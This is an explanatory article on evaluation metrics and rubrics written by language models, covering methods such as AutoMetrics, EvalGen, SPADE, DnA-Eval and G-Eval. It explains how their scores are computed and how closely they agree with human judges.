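# Evaluation metrics and rubrics written by language models, and how well their scores agree with human judges

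## What a generated metric is and what it is compared with

A generated metric is a scoring procedure whose criteria, rubric, prompt or code a language model wrote. Developers use such metrics to grade what other language models produce, such as summaries, chatbot replies, travel plans and code. People remain the standard for judging open-ended writing, but collecting their ratings after every prompt change would be too slow and expensive. Whether a generated metric can substitute for human judges depends on its human agreement, meaning how closely its scores or rankings match theirs.

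Suppose a team has software that writes product descriptions for a web shop. It has collected 80 ratings, each a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on one description, and it wants an automatic score for the next few thousand. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, real dataset. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote search-friendly descriptions of 100 Amazon products from the products' details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded all 100 by hand and found 51 good. The bad ones tended to repeat negative reviews or run too long.

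### Why ready-made scores fall short

The oldest automatic option is to count shared words. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, compares a text with one or more references, which are texts that people accept as good answers. For each length n, usually from one word to four, it computes the share pₙ of the text's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference. It then combines these shares:

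BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

The weights wₙ are usually equal, and BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. If the reference is "keeps coffee hot all day", the candidate "your drink stays warm from morning to night" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference, even though the meaning is similar. "Never keeps coffee hot all day" scores very well despite meaning the opposite.

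This matters less in translation, because the source sentence limits what a good answer can look like. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, accepts BLEU as a good metric for translation but reports that it correlates poorly with human judgment for image captions and dialogue. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that word-overlap scores correlated negatively with human ratings of conversation, at −0.883 for BLEU with sequences of up to four words and −0.799 for ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence. Researchers still use these metrics mostly because they cost almost nothing, according to *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review. The web shop can't use them anyway, because nobody has written reference descriptions for its products.

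A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgments to give any response a single score for quality, without a reference. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoMetrics*, a study of a system that builds metrics from small sets of human feedback, that training a reward model usually requires thousands of labels. One reward model in their collection was trained on roughly 80,000 preference comparisons.

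They also fine-tuned a small language model to predict the human grade directly. On the product descriptions, with 57 training examples, its rank correlation with the human grades was 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their own system reached 0.382. The gap probably reflects a weak training recipe as well as the shortage of labels, because the fine-tuned model did no better (0.039) on a chatbot dataset with 20,324 rated items.

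### The LLM judge

The alternative is to use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Zheng and colleagues studied such judges systematically in 2023 and found that capable models can grade at scale but have systematic biases. The prompt can be very short. For the product descriptions, Ryan and colleagues gave their baseline judge a single line: "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?"

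That prompt is pointwise, because the judge scores one output at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a fuller example, in which the judge writes out its reasoning and then rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a pairwise prompt, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same request, so nobody has to define the difference between a 6 and a 7. But a preference for description A over description B doesn't show whether either is fit to publish, so the web shop needs pointwise scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a similar distinction: pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences for training, while pointwise scoring matters where an application needs calibrated absolute judgments, as in rubric-based grading.

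A judge can work with or without a reference answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) recommends supplying a high-quality one where it exists, partly because it discourages the judge from rewarding length alone. Novel tasks often have no reference answer. Of the 48 existing metrics that Ryan and colleagues collected, 29 require one, so only the other 19 can be used for such tasks.

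### Criteria and two kinds of rubric

A label of "good" or "bad" doesn't specify what the shop means by good. A criterion names one quality on which to grade an output. When Ryan and colleagues had a language model propose criteria for the product descriptions, one criterion rewarded descriptions that omit a product's drawbacks and penalised those that mention a flaw, such as that a cosmetic "may clog pores". A consumer magazine would want the opposite, so criteria of this kind come from whoever commissioned the text rather than from a general notion of good writing.

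A level rubric adds a written description of each score, usually from 1 to 5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reproduces one for grading the grammar of student essays, which runs from "errors in grammar and usage throughout" at level 1 to few or no errors at level 5. One of the generated metrics for product descriptions covers the use of customer reviews. A product description gets a 1 if it has no reviews or only fabricated quotes, and a 5 if it has one or two specific, authentic testimonials that support the product's selling points.

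A checklist rubric is a list of yes/no requirements for one particular prompt, each worth some number of points. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the standard scoring method, which is to add up the points of the items that apply and divide by the total of the positive points. Suppose the checklist for a travel mug description awards 5 points for mentioning the leakproof lid, 3 for a call to action and 2 for staying under 150 words, and deducts 4 for quoting a complaint. A description over 150 words that mentions the lid, urges the reader to buy and quotes a complaint scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4. This method treats the items as independent, so the score can't reflect cases where two small faults together ruin a text. Together, the checklists in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, contain 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured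 Criteria* (2026).

The literature simply uses "rubric" for all of this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria that may include descriptions of performance levels, which covers both kinds. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a different distinction from education research, between analytic rubrics, which score criteria one at a time, and holistic rubrics, which call for a single overall judgment that is quicker to make but less informative.

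### What the human labels look like

The five main datasets of Ryan and colleagues show how much human labels vary. The last column uses a distinction peculiar to their study.

| Dataset | What people judged | Human signal | Items | Status in the AutoMetrics study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | Simplified sentences | Rating from 1 to 100 | 360 | In-distribution |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of chatbot replies | Rating from 1 to 5 | 20,324 | In-distribution |
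| EvalGen | Product descriptions | Good or bad | 100 | Out-of-distribution |
| RealHumanEval | Code suggestions | Programmer accepted or rejected the edit | 5,204 | Out-of-distribution |
| CoGym | Travel plans | Rating from 1 to 5 | 72 | Out-of-distribution |

Pairwise preferences are the other common kind of human judgment. Chatbot Arena, a public platform, ranks language models by having large numbers of people choose between two answers.

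A rating on a scale carries more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote, but it takes longer to give. Shankar and colleagues chose votes because grading every output on every criterion would have taken their users too long, and they describe the result as a noisy yet informative signal. Their software has to treat an output with a thumbs-up as meeting all the criteria. A thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion failed, so a person or a program has to work that out. Behaviour such as accepting a code edit takes no extra effort to collect, but it is an even less direct signal, since a programmer may accept a flawed suggestion that is easy to repair.

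None of these labels is a fixed truth. Several of the nine practitioners who tried Shankar and colleagues' software went back and changed grades they had already given. Two people may also grade the same description differently. The level of agreement among human raters, called the human ceiling, is a reference point for any metric. Inter-judge agreement is how closely several LLM judges match one another, regardless of whether they match human raters.

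Researchers divide the labels before they build a metric. They use the training set to find criteria and fit weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the metric, and the test set only at the end. If someone tries twenty metrics on the same 30 ratings and keeps the best one, it probably fits those ratings by chance, and its score on them will overstate how well it agrees with new ratings. Ryan and colleagues made their design choices on validation data only. On the product descriptions, the configurations they compared scored between 0.353 and 0.522 on the validation set, and the finished system scored 0.382 on the test set. Because 57 of the 100 descriptions were in the training set, only 43 remained for validation and testing combined, so noise could account for much of the difference between the validation and test scores.

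### Measuring the agreement

Those figures are values of Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose people rank five descriptions A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the metric ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Five items make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The metric reverses two of them, A with B and D with E, and orders the other eight as people do. So τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

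When neither ranking contains ties, τ translates directly into a percentage. If a share p of the pairs agree, the remaining 1 − p disagree, and

τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + τ) / 2.

A τ of 0.38 therefore means that the metric orders about 69% of pairs as people do. Flipping a coin would get 50%.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades complicate this because they produce many ties. The 100 product descriptions make 4,950 pairs, but only 51 × 49 = 2,499 of them match a good description with a bad one. In the rest, the human grades are equal, so there is no order to match. The usual correction, τ-b, takes the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs and divides it by the square root of the product of two counts: the pairs untied in one ranking and the pairs untied in the other. Even with this correction, a metric that had no ties and placed every good description above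 every bad one would score 2,499 / √(4,950 × 2,499), or about 0.71. If 0.382 were a τ-b on labels split this evenly, and the metric had no ties, it would mean that roughly 77% of good–bad pairs were in the right order. A τ from a thumbs dataset is therefore not directly comparable with a τ from a 100-point scale.

Four other coefficients turn up in this literature.

- Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the two sets of ranks, so an item far out of place costs more than a swap of neighbours (the five descriptions above give 0.8).
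- Pearson's r measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relation.
- Cohen's κ is the agreement between two raters who assign categories, after subtracting what chance alone would produce.
- Krippendorff's α is a chance-corrected measure of agreement that also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale.

Ryan and colleagues preferred τ because it depends only on order and gives more conservative values than ρ or r. *Autorubric* (2026) uses weighted κ for ordered scales, where 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5, and unweighted κ for yes/no labels.

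### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In machine learning, out-of-distribution data are data unlike those a model was trained on. Descriptions of power tools, for example, would be out-of-distribution for a metric fitted to descriptions of cosmetics.

Ryan and colleagues use these terms differently, calling a task in-distribution if at least one of the 48 metrics in their collection was designed to evaluate it and out-of-distribution otherwise. Existing metrics agreed less with human judges on the out-of-distribution tasks. On the in-distribution tasks, the best existing metric reached a τ of 0.246 for sentence simplification and 0.327 for chatbot helpfulness. On the out-of-distribution tasks, it reached 0.193 for product descriptions, 0.138 for code edits and 0.074 for travel plans. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the type of label and the number of items, so the lack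 of a purpose-built metric may not be the only cause.

The product descriptions would be an in-distribution test in the usual sense of the term, because the training and test items come from the same 100 descriptions and the same two people graded them. A good result on them is evidence that a method works where no purpose-built metric exists, but not that the metric would still work if the products changed from cosmetics to power tools. Ryan and colleagues warn that their metrics may not generalise beyond the data used to build them.

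## Proposing criteria from a task description or from rated examples

The web shop has 80 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, but no list of what separates a good description from a bad one. A language model can propose such a list from the rated descriptions, from the task alone, or from the edits developers have made to their prompt.

### Criteria from rated examples

Ryan and colleagues call their simplest generator Single Criterion. It first separates the high-rated outputs from the low-rated ones, then gives a language model both groups and a description of the task. The model's job is to propose a set number of "axes of variation", qualities that could explain why one group scored higher. The prompt may also name what people rated, which can be as vague as "quality". The model lists the axes with the most important first, and gives each a name and a one-sentence explanation.

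Each axis then becomes a separate metric. The judge's prompt contains the output to grade, the task description, the axis and a suggested range. The judge replies with a whole number from 1 to 5. The system makes ten of these metrics by default, so grading 3,000 descriptions on all ten would take 30,000 calls to the judge.

For product descriptions, one resulting criterion was the strength of the call to action. According to its explanation, good examples have an urgent call tied to a benefit, such as "Order now for seasonal savings", and bad examples have a vague one or none. Another criterion rewards correct Markdown formatting and penalises links. Both explanations refer to "good examples" and "bad examples", but the judge isn't given those examples and has to apply the explanations as general rules.

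Several of these criteria were already in the prompt used to generate the descriptions, which Shankar and colleagues print in full. Its instructions include adding a call to action, using Markdown, and leaving out links and any mention of weaknesses. The shop could have copied these criteria from its own prompt without collecting any votes. Votes can still show which instructions matter to the people grading, and examples can add detail. Urgency, for instance, isn't in the prompt, but the procedure can't show whether that criterion came from the examples or from the model's general ideas about advertising.

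Rated examples probably matter more when the request contains little detail. One request in the travel dataset is just the word "Kauai". The model's proposed criteria for travel plans include whether the itinerary is realistic about time and distance and whether it offers a range of places to stay, neither of which could have been copied from that request.

Ryan and colleagues think researchers have paid comparatively little attention to finding criteria in human feedback. The 2025 work they cite includes VibeCheck, which looks for qualitative differences between language models, and SynthesizeMe, which infers personas to personalise reward models.

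### Criteria from the task alone

In *DnA-Eval*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a model choose the criteria for comparing two answers to the same request before it saw either answer. They reasoned that a teacher can usually write a marking scheme without reading the students' work.

1. The model reads the request and writes three short questions about what would make a good answer. If the dataset already comes with criteria, the method uses those instead.
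2. The model gives each criterion a percentage weight, and the weights add up to 100.
3. The model scores both answers on one criterion at a time, in separate calls, because scores that a model gives in a single call tend to influence one another.
4. Ordinary software, rather than the model, computes each answer's total, Σ wⱼsⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and sⱼ is the answer's score on it. The higher total wins.

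Suppose the request is for a description of a travel mug, and the model scores two candidates out of 10:

| Criterion | Weight | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match the product details? | 50% | 9 | 6 |
| Does it explain the benefits to the buyer? | 30% | 5 | 8 |
| Does it have a clear call to action? | 20% | 4 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.8 | 7.2 |

B wins, but with weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, A would win by 7.25 to 6.95 on the same scores. So the weights can change the winner, and the model has to guess them. Li and colleagues compared how models and crowdworkers ranked the criteria by importance. The models adjusted sensibly to the task, giving creativity less weight in mathematics than in writing. But in most cases a model's ranking differed more from a person's than two people's rankings differed from each other.

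The paper's largest reported improvement, 39.6%, comes from GPT-4 on the FairEval dataset, where agreement with human preferences rose from 42.4% to 59.1% when ties were left out. FairEval supplies its own criteria, so this result doesn't measure how well a model can propose them. Two of the other datasets do test that. On 100 pairs of summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 38% of the time when it scored the answers directly, 48% when it explained its reasoning first, and 53% with DnA-Eval. On a set of deliberately misleading answers, the figures were 70.8%, 75.2% and 77.1%. At least with GPT-4, asking for an explanation was therefore enough to get most of the gain over direct scoring. All the models in the study date from 2023.

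Computing the overall scores with software also helped. When the researchers instead gave ChatGPT its own scores on each criterion and asked it for the overall scores, its agreement on the summaries fell from 60% to 43%. A current model would probably have less trouble with a weighted sum.

Ryan and colleagues tested DnA-Eval as a baseline, with mixed results. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, it reached a τ of 0.353 on travel plans, compared with 0.276 for a judge that used only the original rating question, but the uncertainty on both figures was large. On simplified sentences it reached only 0.042, compared with 0.294. One possible reason is that the method writes new criteria for each request. This isn't a problem when comparing two answers to the same request, because both are scored on the same criteria, but calculating τ across a whole dataset involves comparing scores based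 on different criteria.

### Criteria from the history of a prompt

When developers edit their prompts, they often write down what they care about without meaning to. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns these edits into assertions, which are yes/no checks that run on every output. It is meant for pipelines, in which software fills a prompt template with new data each time and sends it to a language model.

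Their running example is a streaming service that generates notes recommending films to users. The third version of the prompt adds an instruction to be concise. The fourth replaces this with a limit of 100 words, and the seventh forbids any reference to the user's race or other sensitive attributes. Developers typically make edits like these after seeing a bad output, so the edits show what has gone wrong. The final prompt contains the same instructions, but the researchers found that a model tends to miss some of them when it has to write assertions for the whole prompt at once.

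The SPADE researchers studied 19 pipelines from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building software with language models. Each pipeline had between three and 11 versions of its prompt. About 35% of the categories they identified across the edits between versions concerned structure, such as the output format, and 65% concerned content. SPADE has GPT-4 write the criteria in plain English and then turn them into Python functions, some of which call a language model themselves. When the researchers tried to do both steps at once in January 2024, GPT-4 left out assertions that the edits clearly called for.

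A handful of edits often produced more than 50 assertions, many of them redundant. Every extra assertion is another chance to reject a good output. If the shop runs ten assertions that each wrongly fail 5% of good descriptions, and their errors are independent, about 40% of good descriptions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will fail at least one.

SPADE therefore selects assertions as a set. Using a small number of labelled outputs, it looks for the smallest set with enough coverage and a false failure rate below a limit. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one assertion, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail at least one. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but standard optimisation software can solve problems of this size. A useful check may catch nothing in the labelled sample, as a length check does when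 none of the outputs is too long. SPADE can keep such a check if no other selected assertion would catch the same fault. On nine pipelines with about 75 examples each, this approach produced 14% fewer assertions and a 21% lower false failure rate than simpler baselines.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

Nobody reviews SPADE's criteria before it writes the assertions. Several of the same researchers then built EvalGen, which the nine practitioners mentioned earlier tried, to involve a person in the process. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes/no criteria. The user edits, deletes or adds to them, and decides whether code or an LLM judge should check each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate assertions per criterion. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs, and EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best fits the grades.

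It measures the fit by combining coverage, C, with the false failure rate, F:

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

This is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F, so an assertion can't get a high score by failing everything or passing everything.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on the 100 product descriptions and on 84 summaries of medical consultations. SPADE received all the human labels, while EvalGen received 16 per task.

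| | Product: EvalGen | Product: SPADE | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False failure rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 66% | 54% | 48% | 48% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught far more bad outputs with fewer than half as many assertions. It was still a poor filter, catching about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions but also rejecting about 20 of the 51 good ones. The comparison somewhat overstates EvalGen's advantage, because the researchers chose its criteria themselves, and two of them had already graded every output. A shop owner without that experience would probably choose worse criteria.

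The nine practitioners each had up to 40 minutes to build assertions for a prompt that picks out well-known people and things from tweets and describes each in a sentence. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how closely the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. They were less happy with the finished assertions. When asked whether these matched their grades, they gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.8.

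The main reason was that they were still unsure of their own criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and saw two forms of it in five of the nine people. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of. Others kept a criterion but changed what it meant. For example, two participants first rejected any output in which some of the extracted names weren't proper nouns, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. One participant marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer thinking it was bad.

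So people need criteria to grade, but they work out their criteria by grading. This is a problem for both approaches above. A model that writes criteria before there are any outputs, as in DnA-Eval, can't anticipate criteria that people discover by reading outputs. Single Criterion uses outputs, but it assumes that the grades all reflect one standard. If the shop's grader accepts long descriptions at first and starts rejecting them halfway through, long descriptions will appear in both groups and the model may not notice that length matters.

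Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle down if people graded for longer, because their participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, and those outputs change whenever someone changes the prompt or the model. That seems plausible, but nine 40-minute sessions can't show it. One participant advised making everyone look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria. Rechecking the early grades once the criteria have changed would also make sense.

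### Criteria written as code

Some criteria can be scored by code instead of a judge. The code generator in the AutoMetrics study starts from the same axes of variation as Single Criterion, but the model then writes a small Python function that computes a score. The system cleans up the code and runs it on a sample. If the code crashes, a language model gets one attempt to repair it.

The shop's prompt sets a limit of 300 words, so a function for length might look like this:

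```python
def compute_score(text):
    words = len(text.split())
    return min(1.0, 300 / max(words, 1))
```

A description of 250 words scores 1 and one of 400 words scores 0.75. The function takes almost no compute, returns the same score every time, and counts words more reliably than a person would. Developers can also read the code to see what it does. For this reason, several practitioners who tried EvalGen wanted to choose the code themselves, and they found LLM judges harder to trust.

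Code works well for checking surface features of a text, such as length, formatting, or the presence of a link or a required phrase, but badly for criteria that depend on meaning. SPADE generated a function that checked product descriptions for negative reviews by searching for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". The function would miss "the lid leaked on day two" and flag "you won't be disappointed". EvalGen used an LLM judge for the same criterion. Ryan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of chatbot replies, where generated code beat Single Criterion judges on verbosity (a τ of 0.290 against 0.193) but was nearly useless on coherence (0.029 against 0.229).

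Even a criterion that looks simple can be ambiguous. The practitioners all had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the software to ignore "#Nike" in a tweet altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. Both got the same function, which looked for the "#" character and suited only the second practitioner. Running the code on a sample wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the function correctly implements one of the two readings.

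The opposite mistake is to have an LLM judge score something that code could compute. One Single Criterion metric for simplified sentences prompts the judge to assess how easy a text is to read, using standard measures such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. Flesch–Kincaid is a formula based on word and sentence length, and it is among the existing metrics that Ryan and colleagues collected.

### What goes wrong

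Many proposed criteria are too general to help. One criterion for chatbot replies was the factual correctness and reliability of the information, which a judge with a one-line prompt would probably consider anyway. People's approval of a criterion is weak evidence that it is useful. Crowdworkers gave the criteria in Li and colleagues' study average ratings above 4.6 out of 5 for relevance, clarity and comprehensiveness, whichever model had written them. ChatGPT's criteria scored 4.95 for relevance, yet its verdicts on the deliberately misleading answers matched people's only 33.5% of the time, so a model can name sensible criteria and still apply them badly. The crowdworkers did find some criteria vague, and asked for examples of what "a balanced view" would mean.

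Other criteria can't be checked from the text. EvalGen suggested response time as a criterion to one practitioner, although its assertions can check only the input and the output.

Proposed criteria also often overlap. In one run, AutoMetrics selected five metrics for travel plans, including one for "cultural and local integration" and another for "cultural and local experiences". Averaging the five scores would count local culture twice. Fitting the weights to human ratings can reduce this problem, but the duplicate still takes a place that a different criterion could have filled.

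The hardest fault to spot is a criterion based on details that happened to appear in the sample. The metric for cultural integration is a level rubric that gives not mentioning KFC for Christmas as an example of a weak plan's faults. Eating KFC at Christmas is a Japanese custom, and the other levels mention snow monkeys and Sapporo's winter lights, but the same dataset has requests for Hong Kong, Yangzhou and Kauai. A capable judge may treat these details as only examples. It is less likely to ignore the requirement that a top-rated plan have three or more links, which may also come from chance features of the sample.

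Small samples make such accidents almost inevitable. Suppose a model sees five good and five bad outputs and can notice 100 features that have nothing to do with quality, each present in a random half of all outputs. The chance that a given feature appears in at least four of the five good outputs is 6/32, and the chance that it is missing from at least four of the five bad ones is the same. The chance of both is about 3.5%, which doubles to about 7% because the feature could equally be more common in the bad outputs. So around seven of the 100 irrelevant features will look like a real difference. With 20 good and 20 bad outputs and the same 80% threshold, the expected number falls below 0.01.

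That calculation assumes the outputs are independent, and more data doesn't help much if they aren't. In one experiment, Ryan and colleagues generated metrics for an airline customer service agent from 200 rated conversations, but these came from only 25 tasks, each run eight times. Two of the five metrics the system chose had negative weights, meaning that a higher score went with a worse result, and a final filter removed them. The researchers think metrics built from so few tasks are likely to pick up peculiarities of the data. They recommend collecting more varied examples and having someone who knows the field check the criteria for ones that fit the ratings only by chance.

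## G-Eval: generated evaluation steps and probability-weighted scores

A Single Criterion judge can give only five scores, so when it grades thousands of product descriptions, many get the same score. G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, March 2023) produces finer scores. It has a language model write its own grading instructions, and it weights each possible score by how likely the model was to give it.

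### The procedure

Liu and colleagues use the coherence of news summaries as their main example.

1. A person writes a short description of the task and one criterion. The criterion for coherence asks for a well-structured summary that builds from sentence to sentence, and sets a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The prompt ends with the words "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. Its steps for coherence are to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
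3. The model receives all of this again, now with an article and a summary, and a form to fill in. The form asks for scores only and ends with "Coherence:", so the next token (the unit of text a model produces) should be a number.
4. Software reads the probability of each possible score at that position and calculates the average:

score = Σ s × P(s)

Here s runs over the scores on the scale, and P(s) is the probability the model gives to s.

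Liu and colleagues call the list of steps a chain of thought, a term that usually means the reasoning a model writes while working on one problem. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps once for each criterion, before it sees any summary, and reuses them for each one. The steps don't always fit the form. When the model wrote steps for judging how engaging a chatbot's reply is, one of them was to explain the rating briefly, which the form doesn't allow.

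### How weighting breaks ties

The weighted average addresses two problems that Liu and colleagues noticed. One score, such as 3, often dominates, and models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Suppose a judge grades two descriptions of a travel mug and gives the possible scores these probabilities:

| Score | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
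| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted score | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The most likely score is 4 for both A and B, so a judge that reports only that score rates them equal. The weighted scores put A ahead because the model gave more probability to a 5 for A and to a 3 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) states formally that taking the most likely score maps different distributions to one value, while the average can separate them. The average also loses some information, since a certain 4 and an even split between 3 and 5 both give 4.0.

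Ties matter for rank correlation because a metric gets no credit for a pair it leaves tied. Suppose people have ranked 16 summaries of one article, which makes 120 pairs. Even if the judge spreads its whole-number scores as evenly as possible, 18 pairs will tie. If it gives ten of the summaries a 3, at least 45 pairs will tie.

GPT-4 didn't expose token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it fill in each form 20 times at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it. The share of replies with a given score therefore estimates that score's probability, and the average reply estimates the weighted score. With 20 replies for each travel mug description, A would fail to score higher about 4% of the time.

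### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on three sets of human ratings. SummEval has 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat has 360 chatbot replies, and QAGS has summaries rated for whether they contain facts that aren't in the source. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the human ratings. UniEval, the strongest earlier metric overall, uses a smaller model trained to answer questions about a text.

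| Metric | SummEval | Topical-Chat | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | 0.244 | 0.156 |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.585 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.588 | 0.611 |

GPT-4 came first on all three benchmarks, though the QAGS result is little evidence about the procedure, because the QAGS prompt has no generated steps and asks a yes/no question. The SummEval figures are averages of correlations calculated separately for each article's summaries, so they aren't comparable with the τ values from the AutoMetrics study.

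Liu and colleagues tested what each part contributed by removing the parts one at a time from the GPT-4 version and rerunning it on SummEval.

| Version | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| Without the generated steps | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| Without the weighting | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| Only a request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.377 |

The prompt in the last row has no task description, criterion or steps, yet its score is still slightly higher than UniEval's 0.474. So most of G-Eval's lead over UniEval's predecessors, and some of its lead over UniEval, came from using GPT-4. Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising ρ from 0.346 to 0.401. Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 provided its token probabilities, so the weighting didn't require sampling.

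Oddly, removing the weighting raised τ. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, and a small example shows how ties can raise τ-b. Suppose people have ranked 100 pairs with no ties. A weighted metric orders 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, so its τ-b is 0.40. A whole-number metric ties 40 of the pairs and orders 48 of the other 60 correctly, so its τ-b is (48 − 12) / √(100 × 60), or about 0.46. On the 40 tied pairs, the weighted metric was right 22 times and wrong 18 times, which is slightly better than chance but not enough to offset its larger denominator. A team choosing between two descriptions might still prefer the weighted metric, since the whole-number metric often scores both the same.

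Liu and colleagues also warned that the judge may favour text written by language models. They tested this on pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that human judges had already compared. On average, GPT-4 scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher even where people preferred the freelancer's. The gap was small, and the human judges barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.07), so their preferences are a poor standard for detecting bias. The concern is still reasonable, because a model may use the same criteria to write and to grade. Liu and colleagues point out that using such scores as a training reward could make a model fit its own criteria more and more closely.

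### Do the generated steps help?

Later tests suggest that the generated steps don't help reliably. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, reran the procedure with ChatGPT, averaging 20 replies for each text. They also varied what the judge had to write. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
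|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with generated steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only, no steps | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Score, then explanation, no steps | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score, no steps | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The steps raised the correlation with human scores for three criteria and lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference to three criteria and lowered the correlation for whether a reply used the supplied facts. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often only paraphrase the criterion. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) found an average ρ of 0.523 on SummEval both with and without steps. Rewording a rubric also seems to make little difference. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a one-shot rewrite by a language model changed agreement with human judges by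 less than 0.01 on every dataset.

Asking for an explanation helped ChatGPT much more, even when the explanation came after the score and so couldn't have influenced it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its score afterward gives one that is easier to justify. Part of the benefit may come from dropping the "scores only" instruction. When they let ChatGPT answer freely, it mostly replied with just a number, but the correlation for coherence rose from 0.344 to 0.460.

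They also got correlations quite different from the original figures when they used the GPT-4 replies and code that Liu and colleagues had released. The released fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, although people had rated fluency from 1 to 5. The fluency results also didn't use generated steps, while those for the other three qualities did. Given these problems, the original gain of 0.014 from the steps is too small to mean much.

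Some researchers now use the name G-Eval for a much simpler prompt. The system prompt labelled "G-Eval" in *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contains one-line definitions of the four SummEval criteria and an instruction for GPT-5-mini to return four whole-number scores at once, but no evaluation steps. Readers of recent papers therefore need to check which parts of the G-Eval procedure produced a reported "G-Eval score".

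### Does the weighting help?

The evidence for weighting is better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average score with the most likely one on two collections of paired responses, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models. A judge earned one point for scoring the human-preferred response higher and half a point for a tie. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

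When GPT-4o graded each RewardBench response separately from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation, weighting the scores by their probabilities raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. The same change raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from breaking ties. Its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The weighted scores were right on 72% of those pairs, which adds about 3.7 points (0.17 × 22). Wang and colleagues also tried lowering a response's score when the judge gave substantial probability to scores below the average, but this improved GPT-4o's accuracy by only another 0.4 points.

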